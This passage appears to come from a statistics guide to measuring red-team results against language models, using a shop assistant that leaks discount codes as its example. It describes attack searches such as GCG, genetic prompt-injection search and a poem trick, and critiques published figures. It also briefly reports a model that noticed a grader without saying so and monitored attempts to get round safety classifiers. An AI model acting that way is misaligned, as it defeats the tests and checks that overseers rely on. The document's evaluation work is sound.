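Here V is the estimated variance of the methods' true success rates, and s is the standard error of one method's score. In the earlier example, 20 methods each had a true rate of 20%, and the best scored 31% on 50 codes. Their scores would differ about as much as chance predicts, so V and α would be near zero, and shrinkage would bring the 31% back to roughly 20%. But if one method scored 60% and the other 19 scored 10% each, shrinkage would reduce the 60% to about 45%, and the shop would underestimate its most serious threat.

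Conditional inference accounts for the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. Berman and colleagues describe a version by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, which estimates the winner's true rate as the one that would make its score typical, given that it came first. Suppose the best method obtains 15 of 50 codes, or 30%. If an independent runner-up obtained 14, a winning score had to be above 28%, and the estimate for the winner falls to about 17%. If the runner-up obtained 5, the estimate stays at about 30%.

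When the leaders are nearly tied, the conditional interval can become extremely wide or even infinite. Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid, which keeps the conditional interval within a broader one that covers all the candidates at once. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the hybrid was often wider than necessary, but with yes-or-no outcomes and small samples it contained the true value less often than it should have. An interval based on empirical likelihood, which tests possible values by reweighting the observed results, contained the true value close to the intended 95% of the time.

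### When a correction is worth its variance

A correction is an estimate, so it adds noise. It improves accuracy only if it removes more error from selection than it adds in variance. *SOTA or Luck?* includes a simulation with known true scores, modelled on SWE-bench Verified. The root mean squared error in the last column combines bias and noise.

| Correction | Average error in the winner's score | Root mean squared error |
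|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap, with m = N | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Shrinkage | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated sample splitting | +0.06 | 1.64 |

Repeated splitting left almost no bias, but its corrections varied more, so the m-out-of-N bootstrap was slightly more accurate overall. Shrinkage barely reduced bias, probably because the 173 systems differed so widely that it treated most of the leader's advantage as real.

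When one model is clearly ahead, a correction can make its score less accurate by subtracting too much. In another simulation, two models had true scores of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks. Selection inflated the winner's score by less than 0.01 points on average, but the bootstrap correction subtracted about 0.18 points.

Berman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in simulations with 10 to 50 observations per option. They recommend leaving the score uncorrected when the gap between the options is at least 0.8 standard deviations of a single outcome. For attacks, an example would be success rates of 10% and 43%. For smaller gaps, the best choice depends on the purpose. Cross-fitting removes bias well, but shrinkage or the uncorrected score often has a lower mean squared error.

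Whether to correct a score depends on its purpose in red-teaming too. Suppose the contractor picks a method that scored 32% but has a true rate of 25%, while the best method on her list has a true rate of 30%. The 32% overstates the chosen method's rate by 7 points and the best method's by only 2. The shop should correct towards 25% if it wants to know how well the chosen method works, but that correction would make the assistant look too safe if the shop wants to know what an attacker could achieve with the best method.

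### Why an unrecorded search is beyond repair

All these methods correct for luck in the sample, but they can leave systematic scoring errors in place. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows this for decisions such as which city to send refugees to, where researchers often use a predictive model to estimate how people would have fared in other cities. In a simulation where no assignment could improve employment, the standard evaluation still reported gains of around 60%. Bastani and colleagues also prove that splitting the data and training a separate model for the evaluation may not help, because both models can share the same bias. Similarly, if a contractor has learned to exploit a judge's mistakes, holding out codes won't remove those mistakes from her score.

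The corrections require results for every method that could have won, which an unrecorded adaptive search doesn't provide. Suppose the contractor tries the 20 equally good methods but keeps results for only the best three. The best scores about 31%, and the three average about 28%. Shrinkage can't pull the best score below that average, although the true rate is 20%. The bootstrap would remove only about 5 of the 11 points of inflation, because it would repeat a choice between three methods instead of 20.

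If the attacker adapted her messages to the model's replies, even a complete log of them would not be enough, because resampling can't show how attacks she never wrote would have performed. Conditional inference would need a rule for which attacks she would have developed after every possible set of replies, which nobody has. *SOTA or Luck?* lists adaptive submissions and selective reporting as further sources of bias, and SIREN also treats the completed search as fixed.

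The shop can still freeze the attacker that such a search produced and test it on codes the search didn't use. The exact interval then applies to that attacker, however the contractor developed it.

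## Estimating how often failures occur in real use

A held-out attack set or a nested search can show how often a defined attacker obtains a code from the garden shop's assistant. Neither can show how many codes the assistant will give away next month, because that also depends on who writes to it and what they ask. To get the prevalence, the share of real conversations in which the failure occurs, the shop has to add up every kind of conversation:

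prevalence = Σ (share of conversations of this kind) × (failure rate for this kind)

Suppose a skilled attacker obtains a code in 30% of conversations, and an ordinary customer gets one by accident in 0.02%. If one conversation in 10,000 comes from an attacker, the prevalence is 0.023%, and ordinary customers receive nearly nine in ten of the leaked codes. If one conversation in 100 comes from an attacker, the prevalence is 0.32%, and attackers receive 94% of the codes. The assistant and the attack success rate are the same in both cases. Attackers' share of conversations could rise that much in a day if someone posted a working trick on a bargain-hunters' forum.

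Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimising attacks to elicit a failure can find instances too rare to come up in practice, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place.

### What a clean test leaves open

Kaur argues that finding no failures on one kind of input does not limit how high the failure rate could be on another. If a model always fails on a certain group of inputs, and that group almost never appears in the test prompts but makes up nearly all real inputs, the model will pass the test and fail for nearly everyone who uses it.

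If 520 independent held-out attacks on the shop's assistant produce no leaks, the failure rate on such attacks is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. The assistant might still add a discount code to every reply about a late delivery, as an apology. The attacks would miss this because none of them is a complaint about a late delivery. If 5% of customers' conversations are such complaints, at least 5% of conversations will contain a leak.

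To estimate the prevalence from the failure rate on the test, the shop needs a linking assumption about how the two distributions relate. For example, it could assume that no input is more than c times as common in real use as in the test. The prevalence is then at most c times the failure rate on the test, so with c = 10 the limit of 0.57% would become 5.7%. No such c exists for an attack set, because customers ask many things that the set doesn't contain.

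People more commonly assume, often without saying so, that a model that resists attacks will also handle ordinary requests. When this is true, the attack success rate is a loose upper limit on how often failures occur in real use. The apology codes are an example of how the assumption can fail.

Kaur also measured how similar two public attack benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, are to 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's chats with language models. One measure compared the words used, and the other compared meaning, as represented by a neural network. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19, depending on the measure, while their similarity to real queries was about 0.06. On other distance measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them would not show that either represents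 real use.

These measurements cover only ordinary use. Kaur notes that an attack benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary chats and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intend, but knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare it with. A difference in wording does not show whether the failure rate in real use is higher or lower than on the benchmark, but it does mean that anyone who treats a benchmark result as an estimate of prevalence has to defend the assumption behind it.

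### Sampling real conversations

The most direct way to estimate prevalence is to draw real conversations at random and have people review them. This is inefficient when failures are rare. At a prevalence of 0.15%, a sample of 2,500 conversations would contain about four failures.

A classifier that needs little compute can make the sampling more efficient. The shop runs it over every conversation in a month to flag those that might contain a leak. Reviewers then read separate random samples of the flagged conversations and the rest, a method called stratified sampling.

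| | Share of all conversations | Reviewed | Failures found | Failure rate | Contribution to prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1% | 500 | 50 | 10% | 0.10% |
| Not flagged | 99% | 2,000 | 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| All | 100% | 2,500 | 51 | | 0.15% |

Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of all conversations gives an estimated prevalence of 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.05%, or about 0.15%. Counting every flag as a failure would overestimate this at 1%. Dividing the 51 failures by the 2,500 conversations reviewed would overestimate it at 2%, because the sample contains a far larger share of flagged conversations than real use does. Ignoring failures in unflagged conversations would underestimate it at 0.10%.

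A third of the estimate rests on a single conversation. The estimate would have been 0.10% if the reviewers had not drawn that conversation, and 0.20% if they had drawn one more like it. The exact 95% interval for one failure in 2,000 runs from about 0.001% to 0.28%, so the prevalence could plausibly be between 0.1% and nearly 0.4%. One mistaken verdict could also account for the unflagged group's whole contribution, so a second person should check any failure found there.

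Stratifying still reduces the standard error of this estimate to about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.08 for 2,500 conversations drawn without the classifier. More than 90% of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged group, so reading the rest of the flagged conversations would barely improve the estimate. Reading 20,000 unflagged conversations instead of 2,000 would cut the standard error to about 0.02 points. If the classifier produces a score and not just a flag, the shop could also make a third group of conversations that scored just below the threshold, where it would expect to find many of the missed failures.

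### OpenAI's sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports results from deliberately hard tests alongside estimates from real traffic. It describes an update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health clinicians on the update, which concerned users who show signs of psychosis or mania, are at risk of suicide or self-harm, or rely on the chatbot emotionally in an unhealthy way.

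For each of these areas, OpenAI scored the old and new models on more than 1,000 challenging conversations. It selected the test cases adversarially, choosing ones highly likely to produce bad responses, so that models would not score close to 100%. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around its existing models' poor responses. It later built the list for GPT-5.5 the same way. The table compares the August and October versions of the model.

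| Area | Test failures, August | Test failures, October | Fall on the test (calculated) | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

Both documents warn that the error rates on these tests do not represent average production traffic. Without the warning, a reader might wrongly conclude that the August model mishandled almost three quarters of its conversations with people showing signs of psychosis.

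In two of the three areas, failures fell further on the test than in real traffic. Selection would produce this pattern if the August model's poor responses were among those used to choose the test cases, because its failure rate on the test would then start unusually high. But OpenAI may also have trained the new model on cases like those in the test, and the test and the traffic estimates may have used different standards. In at least one area, self-harm, the traffic estimate also reflects additional safeguards that OpenAI rolled out with the new model.

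OpenAI separately estimated that about 0.07% of the users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For suicidal thinking, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, and for emotional reliance, 0.15% and 0.03%. These figures don't measure how often the model responds badly. OpenAI published the percentage by which bad responses in real traffic had fallen, but not the starting rate, so outsiders can't calculate how common bad responses are.

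Multiplying the 8% failure rate by the 0.01% of messages that show signs of psychosis or mania doesn't give a reliable estimate of failures in real use. The result, about eight bad responses per million messages, assumes that responses to all such messages fail as often as those in a hard test. If the hard cases fail more often than typical ones, as OpenAI intended, the estimate will be too high. The calculation also mixes test conversations with individual messages.

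The traffic estimates are uncertain too. OpenAI says that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimates significantly. Its detection system has to trade precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real cases, against recall, the share of real cases that it flags. In the shop's example, precision was 10% and recall was about two thirds, but the shop could estimate recall only because its reviewers had found a failure among the unflagged conversations. People can also disagree about what counts as a failure. OpenAI's clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

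A model that has not launched has no user traffic to sample. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on past conversations with real users, but those users were replying to an older model. A user who gave up after the older model refused might have asked for more if GPT-5.5 had answered.

### Importance weighting

Stratified sampling is a simple case of importance weighting, which allows evaluators to favour inputs that are likely to cause failures and then correct for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability that a random input in real use is x, and q(x) the probability that the evaluators' sampling procedure selects x. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use the following identity, where fail(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise:

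E[fail(x)], with x drawn from p = E[(p(x) / q(x)) × fail(x)], with x drawn from q

The left side is the prevalence. The evaluators estimate it from the right side by adding up the weights p(x) / q(x) of all the failures they found and dividing by the number of inputs they tried.

Flagged conversations made up 1% of the shop's traffic but 20% of its sample, so each has a weight of 0.01 / 0.20, or 0.05. The others have a weight of 0.99 / 0.80, or about 1.24, so one unflagged failure counts as much as about 25 flagged ones. The 50 flagged failures and the single unflagged one have a total weight of 3.74, and dividing by 2,500 gives 0.15% again.

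Weighting works only if the evaluators record how likely each input was to be selected, and if the procedure has some chance of selecting every input that could cause a failure in real use. If the shop had reviewed only flagged conversations, weighting could not have accounted for failures in the others.

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can be used this way if evaluators can compute the ratios p(x) / q(x). They adapted GCG, the automated string search. Their version picks a random position in the input, uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements, and draws one with a known probability. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the whole search sample from a chosen distribution. They could also compute p(x), because in their experiments each token (a word or piece of a word) was drawn independently from a list with known frequencies.

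Nobody knows how likely the contractor was to think of her poem or how likely a customer is to send it, so neither probability is available. An ordinary customer is so unlikely to type an optimised string of apparently random characters that even a thousand successes with it would add almost nothing to the estimated prevalence. The string could become more common if someone published it and other people began to copy it, so the weights would hold only for the period in which the shop had estimated p(x).

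An adaptive procedure can still have known selection probabilities. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of adaptive cluster sampling in ecology, in which researchers who find a rare species in one plot also search the neighbouring plots. Because they follow a fixed rule when adding plots, they can correct for the additions with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each observation by the inverse of its probability of being included. A program that writes attacks could similarly record the probability of each choice it makes, but the shop would still need to know how often customers send such messages.

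### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, the shop's reviewers will almost certainly never read one. Jones and colleagues try to forecast such failures from a much smaller test by estimating each message's elicitation probability, which they define as the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in one reply to it. A message that causes the behaviour once in 5,000 attempts will usually look harmless if the evaluators send it once, but its elicitation probability still helps them estimate the risk.

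Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities tend to grow in a regular way with the number of messages. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). By extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, the highest scores should often follow a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × score + b

The score here is the one that only one message in n exceeds. Evaluators fit a and b to the ten highest scores in their test and extend the line to larger n. On this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The table gives an invented example in which that factor is two thirds.

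| Number of messages | Chance of a leak from the riskiest message | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. They ran the tests on two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could compute without sampling replies.

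The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It was also more likely to give developers false confidence, because its estimates were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

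In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time. They also tested it on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, varying the model's system prompt instead of the request. The average error on these questions was 5 percentage points overall, but 14 points when no prompt in the test had made the model favour the unwanted action.

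Developers may care more about whether any failure will occur than about the riskiest message. If 100,000 messages each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a leak, the probability of at least one leak is about 63%. Forecasts of the probability of at least one failure, based on 1,000 requests, were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

All of these forecasts assume that the test messages and real users' messages come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, and considered only attackers who don't adapt. The researchers suggest building the test from past usage or a small trial with real users. A forecast based on the contractor's messages would predict the failures from 100,000 more messages of the same kind, not from customers' messages.

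Wu and Hilton studied even rarer events in a much simpler setting. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and estimated the probability that a random input would make a model output a particular next token. They measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs, and these ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method could make only about 65,000 model calls, too few to expect even one occurrence by ordinary sampling.

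On the four-layer model, the method adapted from GCG was typically off by a factor of about five, calculated from the paper's average squared errors. Using the same estimate for every token would have produced an error of a factor of 14. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities of other tokens, which evaluators of a real system wouldn't know.

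Importance weighting also has to find at least one input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy by treating the output as random. They therefore tried another method, which splits the model's internal activations into two parts, recombines parts from different inputs, and counts how many combinations would produce the target token. Its estimates were off by a factor of about nine on the four-layer model, partly because the two parts are not independent.

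*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that the input searches often find nothing for the rarest tokens and return an estimate of zero. The paper's method works on the activations and divides the rare event into a series of more common steps. If one activation in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on through six thresholds, the estimated probability is one in a million. At each step, the program discards the activations that fall short and makes varied copies of the ones that pass, so that it can keep exploring.

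This method did better than the recombination method on the one- and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice should depend on which error would be worse. Their experiments used small models and single tokens, so they do not show that either method could estimate how often a chatbot gives away a discount code.

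### Adaptive bias in software fuzzing

Software testers have a similar problem with searches that adapt to earlier results. A fuzzer looks for errors in software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. A blackbox fuzzer draws every input from the same distribution, whereas a greybox fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and generates variations on them.

After a blackbox campaign, testers can estimate the chance that the next input will reach new code by counting the parts of the code that exactly one input has reached. If there are 20 such parts after 10,000 inputs, the Good–Turing estimate is 20 / 10,000, or 0.2%. The method comes from statistics, and ecologists use a similar one, taking many species seen only once as a sign that others are still to be found.

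A greybox fuzzer breaks the assumption behind this estimate because its chance of discovering a given error increases as it learns. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, they found that it makes estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially understate the risk that remains after a greybox campaign has found no errors. An engineer who trusted these estimators might need to run the campaign for orders of magnitude longer to reach the risk level she thought she had already reached.

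The contractor's success rate jumped from 1% to 30% after she thought of asking for poems. If we treat an adaptive search like hers as a random sample, we can therefore underestimate how much the attacker is about to find.

How long adaptive bias lasts is less clear. *STADS* (2018) shows it in the first 48 hours of one fuzzing campaign and reports that it shrinks as new discoveries become rarer. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) published a plan to test this, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, before collecting results. The plan is to start fuzzers from the same inputs, with and without feedback, and measure the bias as the difference in how many new parts of the code the next input reaches. They note that the bias might shrink, level off or grow again. A red team could make a similar comparison by letting one attacker see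 the assistant's replies and hiding them from another.

Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, offer a partial correction. A fuzzer's behaviour changes little over a short stretch of a campaign, so they cut the record into stretches and shuffle the results within each one. Each shuffled stretch then resembles a blackbox campaign, to which the usual estimators apply. They fit a line to the logarithms of these estimates and extend it to predict how fast the fuzzer will reach new code. On four of five programs, the prediction error was at most a tenth of that of a standard method from biostatistics.

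The shop would struggle to copy this correction. A fuzzer tries enormous numbers of inputs and records exactly which parts of the code each one reaches, while the contractor sends a few thousand messages, and there is no agreed list of the ways an assistant can fail. The correction also predicts only what the same search will find next, and the search's inputs still aren't a sample of what customers write.

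## Checking a published red-team figure

Most readers of a published attack success rate can't rerun the test, but they can check what the publisher disclosed about it, which is often not much. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents gave enough information to work out how far the trials depended on one another.

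### Seven questions, in order

A figure can still be correct when an answer is missing, but it can't support some of the claims people might base on it. The question about sample size comes late because, as Chouldechova and colleagues stress, an error margin accounts for chance variation but not for a badly chosen measure.

1. Where did the cases come from? They might be a random sample of goals, a public benchmark or attacks that someone saved because they had worked. If the publisher doesn't explain, the rate describes only those cases. It says nothing about attacks in general or, as OpenAI warns about its own hard tests, about ordinary use.
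2. Which model did the attackers tune their attacks on? Without this, readers can't use the rates to rank models, because attacks tend to suit the model they came from.
3. Did anyone select the cases before splitting them? If this is unclear, "held-out" may mean only that nobody trained on the cases. They could still all be past successes, so the rate can't stand for everything the attackers tried.
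4. Who judged the responses, and did the attack search use the same judge? An unknown judge rules out firm claims about real harm. A very low rate could consist mostly of false alarms, and a high one could come from attacks that fool the judge.
5. What did the evaluators count? If they don't give the unit and the number of attempts, readers can't compare the rate with any other. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to setting one treatment's three-year survival rate against another's two-year rate. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200.
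6. How many independent trials were there? Without a number, there is no error margin, and a small difference between two models may be luck.
7. What had the developers, the attackers and the model seen before? If nobody knows, the result can't support a claim about unfamiliar attacks. Six days after publishing OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added a clarification of which alignment tests it had built after training the model. Developers can't have trained that model on a test that didn't exist yet.

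### Warning signs

The numbers themselves can suggest a problem, even when the publisher leaves some of these questions unanswered.

| Sign | Likely explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A rate near 100% on the model used to build the set | The builders kept only attacks that had worked on it | The number of attacks they tried, including failures |
| A large drop when the same attacks run again on the same model | Many of the first successes were lucky | Rates from fresh runs only |
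| A much lower rate on other models | The attacks fit the model they came from | A separate search against each model |
| A patched model that scores zero | The developers trained on these attacks, or the model now refuses harmless requests too | Unfamiliar attack families, a new search and a test with ordinary requests |
| The highest rate among many attacks on a few cases | The best attack was partly lucky | Every attack's result, and the share of cases in which any attack worked |

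None of these signs proves that the figure is misleading. For example, a model might fail almost every test because it has almost no protection.

The highest success rate among several attacks can overstate how well that attack works and understate what an attacker who tries them all can do. Suppose six attacks each have a 5% chance of working on any case, independently of one another, and the evaluators try them all on 40 cases. The highest measured rate will average nearly 10%, about twice the attack's true rate. But an attacker who tries all six on each case will succeed in about 26% of cases.

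### Claude 2 and the 328 prompts

The Claude 2 model card is from 2023 and now of historical interest, but its counts are unusually exact. It reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced at least one harmful response in five tries. Kaur calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts.

The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, but it reports that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of the responses to it. If that means two or three harmful responses out of five, and the other three prompts produced between one and five each, the total was between 5 and 18 out of 1,640, or 0.3% to 1.1%. The prompt that failed about half the time also suggests that responses to the same prompt tend to fail together, so the 1,640 responses aren't independent trials.

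Calling the prompts "held-out" doesn't answer the third question. Someone could have chosen them because earlier models had failed on them, and then kept them out of training.

| The evidence supports | It does not support |
|---|---|
| "For 4 of 328 held-out prompts, at least one of five responses was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal." | "Claude 2 gives a harmful response 1.2% of the time." |

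### The highest of six attacks on 40 cases

He et al. report that RETA, their defence against prompt injection, kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. They disclose enough to answer most of the seven questions.

He and colleagues chose each of the 40 cases because at least one simple fixed attack had worked on the undefended model, and they drew up a new list for each target model. They also used these simple attacks to start RETA's training, although on different tasks, so the list might give RETA an advantage over its rivals.

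On the model Qwen3-4B, the most successful attack against RETA was Genetic Search, a program that repeatedly rewrites an injection and builds on the most promising versions. It succeeded in 3 of the 40 cases, or 7.5%, with an exact 95% interval of 1.6% to 20.4%, so the true rate could well be above 10%. The six attacks had seven successes in total. An attacker who tried all six would have succeeded in three to seven of the 40 cases, or 7.5% to 17.5%, depending on how many of the successes were on the same cases.

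The attacks may also have been weak. With a budget of 200 attempts per case, Genetic Search succeeded in only 23 of the 40 cases against the undefended model. A simple fixed attack had worked in each of the 17 cases it missed, so Genetic Search could easily have missed weaknesses in RETA too.

He and colleagues also use the 40 cases to argue that fixed attacks make defences look too good. For each of seven existing defences on Qwen3-4B, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. But the fixed-attack figure covers all 420 cases, while the adaptive figure covers only the 40 vulnerable ones.

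The difference in test cases could matter a great deal for PIGuard, a detector. The most successful fixed attack got past it in 24 of 420 cases (5.7%), and the most successful adaptive attack in 20 of 40 (50%). If 20 of those 24 cases were among the 40, the fixed attack would have scored 50% there as well. That much overlap is unlikely, and Nasr and colleagues also found PIGuard weak against adaptive attacks. But measuring how much of the rise comes from adaptation would require running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases.

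| The evidence supports | It does not support |
|---|---|
| "The most successful of six adaptive attacks got past RETA in 3 of 40 cases chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable." | "Adaptive attackers succeed against RETA less than 10% of the time." |
| "Seven defences did worse against adaptive attacks on 40 vulnerable cases than against fixed attacks on all 420." | "Letting attackers adapt raised their success rate by 20 points." |

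### The system card for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated behavioural audit. An investigator model probes the target model in simulated situations, including attempts at misuse. The situations come from a list of about 1,600 descriptions, most handwritten. Anthropic ran about 3,200 sessions for each model, and a separate judge model scored the target's behaviour on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it tested.

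This design suits comparisons between models, because the investigator can respond to each target and the list isn't just a collection of attacks that beat one of them. But the list isn't a random sample of what users ask. Anthropic had another Claude model review a draft of its alignment findings, and the review noted limited coverage of situations where a model directs other AI agents. Each description was used in only about two sessions, so the 3,200 sessions amount to at most 1,600 independent trials, and fewer if some descriptions are alike.

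Anthropic states that its alignment tests share no prompts, tools or detailed scenario designs with training, except where marked. That makes memorised answers less likely. But it also tested successive versions of the model throughout the later stages of training, and the results could have influenced its choices even if no test prompt entered the training data. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found cases in which Opus 5 was aware of a grader without mentioning it, so the model may behave differently outside tests.

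The card also contains a figure closer to prevalence. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored responses. The monitored responses came from internal use and included some test transcripts, so the figure doesn't describe customers' conversations. It also leaves out any attempts the monitoring missed.

The card's prompt-injection results attracted more attention. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) relays a benchmark result in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan and two government institutes, and it has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. TechFeed describes the attacks as highly versatile,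 which suggests that the developers selected attacks that work in many settings. A reader would need to know which models the developers used for that selection to interpret the tenfold gap.

Two tests in the card rank Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 differently, so anyone who calls one of them "more robust" has to say which test they mean. Opus 5 did better on the benchmark, at 2.0% against 5.9%, but worse in a separate prompt-injection test without safeguards, at 3.70% against 0.93%.

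The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* relies on 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of attacks like these is about 2.3%.

| The evidence supports | It does not support |
|---|---|
| "In simulated situations based on 1,600 descriptions, a judge model found that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than the other models tested." | "Opus 5 cooperates with misuse less often in real use." |
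| "On this set of 1,130 attacks, attackers succeeded ten times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5." | "An attacker who practises on Opus 5 will succeed only 2% of the time." |
| "No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios." | "Opus 5 has solved prompt injection in browsers." |

### A short reporting form

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for reporting tests that found no failures. The shorter form below works for any red-team figure and adds fields for selection, attack development and exposure. The entries are for the garden shop, and the results are invented.

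| Field | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | The assistant can hold discount codes without a filter on its replies |
| Target model | The launch version, with its system prompt and temperature fixed and no filter |
| Source of cases | 50 codes drawn at random from 400 planned promotions |
| Selection | None after the draw; the log includes every failed attempt |
| Attack development | One day of practice on this assistant, with 20 expired codes |
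| Attackers and budget | Three professional testers; 100 messages or two hours per code |
| Judge | A test copy of the checkout, then a member of staff |
| Counting rule | A code counts once if any message obtained it |
| Exact counts | 12, 15 and 18 of 50 codes |
| Independent trials | Three campaigns, all on the same 50 codes |
| Rate and margin | 30%, ±15 points for differences between testers |
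| Positive control | All three testers found a weakness planted in a copy of the assistant |
| Exposure | No earlier test used these codes, and the developers saw no results until all three campaigns had ended |
| Claim supported | "Skilled testers who had practised on the assistant obtained 30% of new codes, on average, within 100 messages." |
| Claim not supported | "The assistant gives away a code in 30% of conversations." |
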